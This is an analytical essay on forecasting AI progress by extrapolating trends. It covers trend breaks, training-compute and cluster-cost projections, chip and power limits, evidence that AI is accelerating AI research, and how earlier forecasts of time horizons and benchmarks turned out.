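Across 38 trends, AI Impacts found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, but only 20 were robust. Fourteen of those were large, and they came from ten events. About a third of the trends had at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts picked trends that it suspected had jumps, so it treats these frequencies as a loose upper bound. Neither of the two AI cases showed a jump of over ten years. One was the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. The other was error rates in image recognition when AlexNet, an early deep neural network, won the 2012 ImageNet contest, though AI Impacts had only two earlier years of results to compare it with.

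The ten-year threshold is too coarse for most AI forecasts. If training compute grows 4.6 times a year, ten years of progress is a factor of about 4 million. A sudden tenfold jump would make many forecasts badly wrong, but it would fall below the threshold because it equals only about a year and a half of progress.

Whether a change counts as a jump depends on the curve used as the trend. AI Impacts looked at the size of the British Royal Navy's largest class of warship from 1637 to 1876. Against linear or exponential trends, tonnage jumped more than ten years ahead eleven times and displacement did so six times. Against a hyperbolic curve, none of these jumps exceeded ten years. The *Great Eastern*, a huge civilian ship, was about 400 years early on the exponential trend and 11 or 13 years early on the hyperbolic one. A forecaster who picks the curve after seeing the data can make most breaks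 disappear, so anyone who claims that a trend has broken should name the curve they used.

Some breaks change the slope as well as the level. After a new superconducting material appeared in 1987, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. A change in slope makes a long forecast less accurate than a change in level does, because the error keeps growing.

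### Breaks in AI's own series

Training compute has had one very large change of slope. Epoch AI estimated in 2022 that compute had doubled about every 20 months before deep learning, roughly in line with Moore's law, and about every six months since 2010. Extending the older trend from 2010 to 2022 would have underestimated compute in 2022 by a factor of about 100,000.

For its projection, Epoch AI assumed that the fast trend would eventually give way to the slow one. It gave weights of 75%, 20% and 5% to the fast trend lasting another 8, 12 and 18 years. It then simulated 10,000 paths, drawing a different end date and different growth rates for each. For 2030, the median was about 5 × 10^28 operations, and the range ran from about 90 times below the median to about 6 times above it. A regression on the fast trend alone would give a symmetrical band on the log scale and hide the wider spread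 of low outcomes. The shape of the range depends heavily on the weights, which were Epoch AI's best guesses.

Growth in the supply of chips has slowed recently. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that supply grew roughly sixfold in 2023, and since 2024 it has grown 2.5 times a year. Extending the 2023 rate for two years would have given a projection of 36-fold growth, while the later rate gives about sixfold growth over the same period. There are signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

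### Testing a projection against its causes

A forecaster can also ask what would have to happen for the trend to continue. Training compute is the product of three things:

compute = spending on the cluster × computing speed per dollar × length of the training run.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) splits the growth of compute in the largest training runs into growth in hardware spending, price-performance and training time. It estimates that compute grows by a factor of 4.6 a year and spending by a factor of about 3. If price-performance improves by 35% a year, runs must also get about 14% longer each year to account for the rest.

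Splitting a trend this way may not make the forecast much more accurate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on cumulative production with forecasts based on time alone. The production-based forecasts were only slightly more accurate, and the two methods usually missed in the same direction by similar amounts. Splitting the trend is useful mainly because it exposes assumptions that people can check.

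Spending is the easiest to check. Epoch AI wrote in May 2025 that clusters then under construction cost on the order of $10 billion. If the largest cluster at the end of 2026 costs that much and the cost triples every year, it will reach $30 billion at the end of 2027, $90 billion in 2028, $270 billion in 2029 and $810 billion in 2030. If the starting figure is three times too low, the cost will reach each of these amounts a year earlier. If training runs stop getting longer, spending has to grow by a factor of 3.4 a year to keep compute on trend, and the figure for the end of 2029 rises to about $400 billion. These are prices for whole clusters, and each cluster would train many models over its life.

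Investors might pay that much if revenue keeps up. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024, 4.7 in 2025 and an annualised 8 in early 2026. This is at least as fast as the spending trend requires. But if that trend continued, one cluster would cost more than $7 trillion at the end of 2032, so spending growth almost certainly has to slow by then.

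Chip supply may be a problem sooner. With spending tripling and price-performance improving 35% a year, the largest cluster gets about 4 times faster each year, while new chip capacity grows 2.5 times. The largest cluster's share of new chips would therefore grow about 1.6 times a year. If it took 5% of new capacity in one year, the largest cluster four years later would need about a third of that year's new capacity.

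Electricity is another limit that the dollar figures don't show. If a gigawatt supports about $30 billion of hardware, a $270 billion cluster needs 9 gigawatts, about the output of nine large nuclear reactors. When Epoch AI added up the power all its projected training runs would need in 2030, the total was unreasonably high in two of its three scenarios, so Epoch lowered its spending assumptions.

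Longer training runs can make up for only a little of this. If run length grows 14% a year, a three-month run becomes a six-month run in a little over five years. A longer run also ties up the chips for longer, and the finished model relies on methods chosen when training began.

Epoch AI expressed its remaining uncertainty as scenarios:

| Scenario | Largest cluster in 2030 | Main assumption about spending |
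|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | Developers finish the clusters under construction, then spending levels off |
| Median | $200 billion | Spending grows about 3 times a year until 2030, then 20% a year |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | Investors expect widespread automation, and construction goes faster than expected |

Scenarios suit this problem because a decision to stop building bigger clusters would be a single large change, rather than the sum of many small yearly shocks. But Epoch AI gives no probabilities for its three scenarios, and calls the outer two plausible extremes. Its 80% interval for each scenario covers only uncertainty about the inputs that all three share, such as price-performance and run length. The intervals leave out uncertainty about spending, even though spending differs by a factor of 33 between the outer scenarios.

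### Acceleration from AI itself

Unlike the limits above, which would all slow a trend, AI research done by AI could speed one up. The best evidence that this has begun comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

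The main public measurement comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval assumes METR's method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated.

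METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The claim implies a very large speed-up in researchers' work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that if training compute grows no faster than before, algorithmic progress must be perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double the pace of overall progress. Algorithmic progress depends on both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' work must speed up by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10 times because ideas get harder to find as research goes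 faster. Anthropic staff informally report about 12 times. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of that acceleration is due to AI. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments, which also speeds up research. Accounting for this extra compute brings AI's share below 50%. METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out, because experiments use separate compute.

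nostalgebraist raises a more basic objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. Progress in OpenAI's models also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and nobody credited AI researchers then. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025, so they may have had the same speed-up later. This would help explain why the estimate shrinks when METR includes other developers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise finds a trend two to three times as steep for reasoning models on three of four measures, though it could not determine the exact growth rate.

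A late switch to reasoning models should raise the slope once and leave it there, while AI-driven research should keep making it steeper. A year of data is hardly enough to tell the two explanations apart. Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the acceleration is real, but concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could show a single step up at Claude Mythos with no change in slope. The case for a steeper slope depends on models that Anthropic has not released.

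The acceleration may not continue, even if AI caused it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling rules out the view that a shortage of compute for experiments already severely limits research. It does not rule out such a shortage later, which Davidson always found more plausible.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, brought its forecast forward sharply in response to METR's estimate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's figures to mean that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast. Assuming no deliberate slowdown, they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, defined as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given even odds of this happening by the end of 2028.

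Their simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement among these dates is weaker support than it looks, because several of the methods use Anthropic's own reports or METR's estimate. If Tadepalli is right that AI's share is below half, the speed-up from AI is less than about 1.4 times, rather than 1.7.

Their full model gives the earliest date, February 2027, but it had not predicted the acceleration. Even its most aggressive version had put the chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November 2026 below 4%. To update it, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, so the new date comes from runs that were extreme in the earlier forecast. They published the update quickly, warn that it may contain modelling errors, and have not settled on why the earlier version was wrong.

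## How past projections have turned out

Nobody has scored AI projections systematically. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Without resolved forecasts, nobody can check whether a forecaster's 80% intervals contain the outcome 80% of the time. The partial record includes a few pure extrapolations, in which the forecaster simply extended a trend line, but more often the forecaster also adjusted the result by judgement.

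### Compute and cost

The best-known early compute trend came from OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018). Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5 times a year. Their series ran from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from October 2017. They published no projected figure but judged that the trend could continue for several more years.

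Amodei and Hernandez estimated that the hardware for the largest training runs of the time cost a few million dollars. If price-performance improved by 35% a year, spending would have had to multiply by about 8.6 each year for the compute trend to continue. Starting from $5 million in 2018, it would have reached about $230 billion in 2023 and $2 trillion in 2024, twice their estimate of the world's yearly hardware budget.

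Compute kept growing, but much more slowly than the trend of doubling every 3.4 months. AlphaGo Zero took about 1.6 × 10^23 operations by OpenAI's estimate, and GPT-3 took about twice as many in 2020, when the trend implied 500 times as many. For GPT-4's release in March 2023, the trend implied 9 × 10^28 operations, more than 4,000 times Epoch AI's estimate of about 2 × 10^25. Part of the error arose because the trend ended with AlphaGo Zero, which was an unusually large run for its date. Epoch AI's longer series, which includes far more models, gives the doubling time of five to six months quoted earlier.

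Nobody seems to have published a score for any of Epoch AI's projections of compute or cost. The main ones run to 2030, so it is too early to score them. Scoring them may be hard even then, because outsiders' estimates of a single model's training compute can be wrong by a factor of four. For costs, the closest thing to a scored record is Farmer and Lafond's set of hindcasts, which covers 53 technologies but no AI models.

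### Capability

METR's first time-horizon paper, from March 2025, allows a fairly clean test of pure extrapolation. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of roughly an hour. Extrapolating 21 months ahead gives a horizon of 8 hours at METR's long-run doubling time of seven months, and 38 hours at the faster four-month doubling time that METR thought possible.

Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's chart in November 2026, adding much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours and the figure refers to 50% success, the long-run trend line's projection was about five times too low and the recent trend line's was almost exactly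 right. Some of that accuracy is luck, because METR's change of tasks in January 2026 raised recent models' horizons.

Cotra used the same data to make a forecast on January 14, 2026. Extending the trend since 2019 from Claude Opus 4.5's five hours gave a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours in case the faster recent rate was real, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours.

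Five weeks later METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimate was very noisy, but with ten months to go it was only one doubling short of Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year. Of 19 software tasks that should take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. In March Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

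The November figure of about 40 hours is at Cotra's original 80th percentile. With a 3.6-month doubling time, Opus 4.5's five hours would grow to about 60 by the end of December. So the January forecast was probably too low, and the March correction may have been too high.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored a wider set of forecasts against 18 months of progress. Several came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects forecasts from AI experts, the public and "superforecasters", people with strong records of forecasting geopolitical events. Todd joined the panel in August 2025. All the forecasts in the table are judgements, though Todd's drew on trend lines. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming.

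| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters: 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Todd: 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 6 hours | On track in October 2026 |
| Superforecasters: annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
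| Todd: annualised revenue of frontier AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | May prove too high |

Superforecasters underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

Todd's FrontierMath forecast was wrong about the rate of progress as well as the level. Todd forecast scores of 32% in 2026 and 97% in 2030, a rise of about one log-odds unit a year. Actual scores rose by more than four units a year between the end of 2025 and September 2026.

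Todd's main explanation is hedging. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the new one. Todd also gave too little weight to further acceleration and thought about scores in percentage points, even though a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

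Hedging was not obviously a mistake. In the earlier example of five hours growing for 13 months, the slow trend gives 18 hours and the fast one 48. A forecast of 29 hours is wrong by a factor of about 1.6 in either case, which is fine if its interval includes both. The misses are also weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses would be, because forecasts of mathematics, coding and revenue all depended on whether the fast trend would last and were likely to miss together. If progress had slowed to the old rate, many of the same forecasters would have looked too bullish on everything.

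Some forecasters looked too bullish in 2025. ryan_greenblatt had found the arguments for very fast progress that year fairly compelling and thought such progress might mean an eight-hour time horizon by August, but GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, seemed too fast a few months later. Its forecast was a judgement based partly on an extrapolation in which time horizons grow faster than exponentially. Commenters on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that the scenario needed a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, by the end of August 2025, when the best score was about 75%. Its curve also put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes.

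*AI 2027* has since held up much better. Todd, citing the AI Futures Project's own scoring, reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, which puts the world about two to five months behind it after 18 months. Revenue has grown faster than the scenario projected. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. *AI 2027* described the course of events its authors considered most likely, which came earlier than their median forecast, so a lag of a few months is a good result.

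The largest miss Todd describes was on a question with no obvious trend line to extrapolate. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven that each carry a $1 million prize) was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027, partly because of an expected gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

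### Benchmark tasks and real work

Models can score higher on benchmarks than forecast and still have little effect elsewhere. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that time horizons projected from benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research.

Naam compares two estimates of the 80% horizon, one converted from ECI scores to METR's time horizons and the other based on data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. For the same models, the ECI-based estimate is 33 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times the one inside Google. For the best model on September 1, 2026, the ECI-based estimate is 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes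 at Google.

The smaller ratios are more credible. If Naam used the same internal horizons for both comparisons, ratios of 33 and 41 imply benchmark horizons of 6 to 7 hours. That is consistent with what Todd judged in October, that the 80% horizon was on track to reach 6 hours by the end of the year. The figure of 26.7 hours is about four times higher, so the ratios of 133 and 177 probably include a large conversion error.

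OpenAI's results also show a large gap. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. A logistic curve that passes through 46% at about three hours and 80% at 12 minutes crosses 50% at a little over two hours. METR's figure of about 40 hours is nearly 20 times that.

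The supporting evidence for Google is only indirect. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a Google safety report, finds that AI has not significantly accelerated the company's AI research from end to end, although it is automating some parts. This is consistent with a short horizon on real work, but it does not test the factor of 41.

Part of the gap arises because METR's human times come from people new to the task, while OpenAI's staff already know their projects. The amount of human help matters too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company has an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction. But over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. A horizon of a few days with human help is therefore compatible with a 12-minute horizon without it.

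Naam records three objections. The first is that the ECI may not be the ideal measure, which is a fair criticism of the 26.7-hour estimate. The second is that Anthropic may be far ahead. That would not affect the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare models within each company, but Anthropic's staff might see longer horizons. The third is Naam's complaint that Anthropic has not released data detailed enough to check.

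The remaining objection is that some of the real tasks were impossible. Suppose 15% of them were impossible for anyone, perhaps because the request was unclear or the idea behind it was wrong. A model would then need to succeed on 94% of the feasible tasks to reach 80% overall. If success falls with task length as it did for GPT-5 on METR's tasks, the impossible tasks would shorten the 80% horizon by a factor of about 5.5, but the 50% horizon by a factor of only 1.6. They could therefore explain much of the 33-fold gap at 80% success, but much less of the 20-fold gap at 50%.

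A constant gap would delay the forecast dates without changing the growth rate. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest rate. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend from June to October 2026. But four months is a short period, and OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work, which would hold down success rates even as the models improved. If growth stays slower on a fixed set of real tasks, METR's trend will overstate progress by more each year.

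METR's November update also found weaker results on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

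This is probably because reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. Models are still improving at such tasks. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But two verbal ratings are not enough to fit a trend, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

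### What a point on the line means

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares raise a more basic objection in *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that building superhuman AI with current methods would lead to human extinction. In the supplement, they accept that extending a steady trend line by a year or two often works, but argue that nobody knows how high the line must go before AI is smarter than people. For example, a forecaster can project perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but cannot say in advance what perplexity a model needs to play chess at a given level. Researchers have to run the model to find out.

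Lewis (2026) writes in *General capability* that no existing measure shows how much better one model is than another. Scores can rank models, but equal differences in score need not be equal differences in ability. If ability were proportional to the time horizon, the improvement from Opus 4.5 (5 hours) to Opus 4.6 (12 hours) would exceed all earlier progress combined. The spacing of ECI scores depends on Epoch AI's choice of the logistic function, and Lewis notes that other functions can fit the data as well.

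Lewis also questions whether the 2024 speed-ups in the ECI and the time horizon confirm each other. People design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, so both measures could contain the same artefact. This is a bigger problem for claims that progress is accelerating than for forecasts of when a model will reach a given score, because rescaling the axis does not change that date as long as the scores stay in the same order.

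Part of the objection doesn't apply to METR's scale, because it measures human working time, which has a meaning outside the test. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". That only compares it with other benchmarks, and forecasters still have to judge what horizon would count as a superhuman researcher. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs, and expects horizons across economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. The scale's meaning also becomes less clear as tasks get longer, because most projects lasting months require back-and-forth with a manager or colleagues, which METR's tasks don't include.

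Another defence is that a forecast can be useful without giving a date for smarter-than-human AI. Sarma and colleagues argue that trends in compute help with prediction because they follow from hardware economics. They recommend using forecasts to plan for a range of futures, and revising the plan when certain observable events occur. One event they suggest is AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own. METR's November results suggest this is close, while OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests it is further away.
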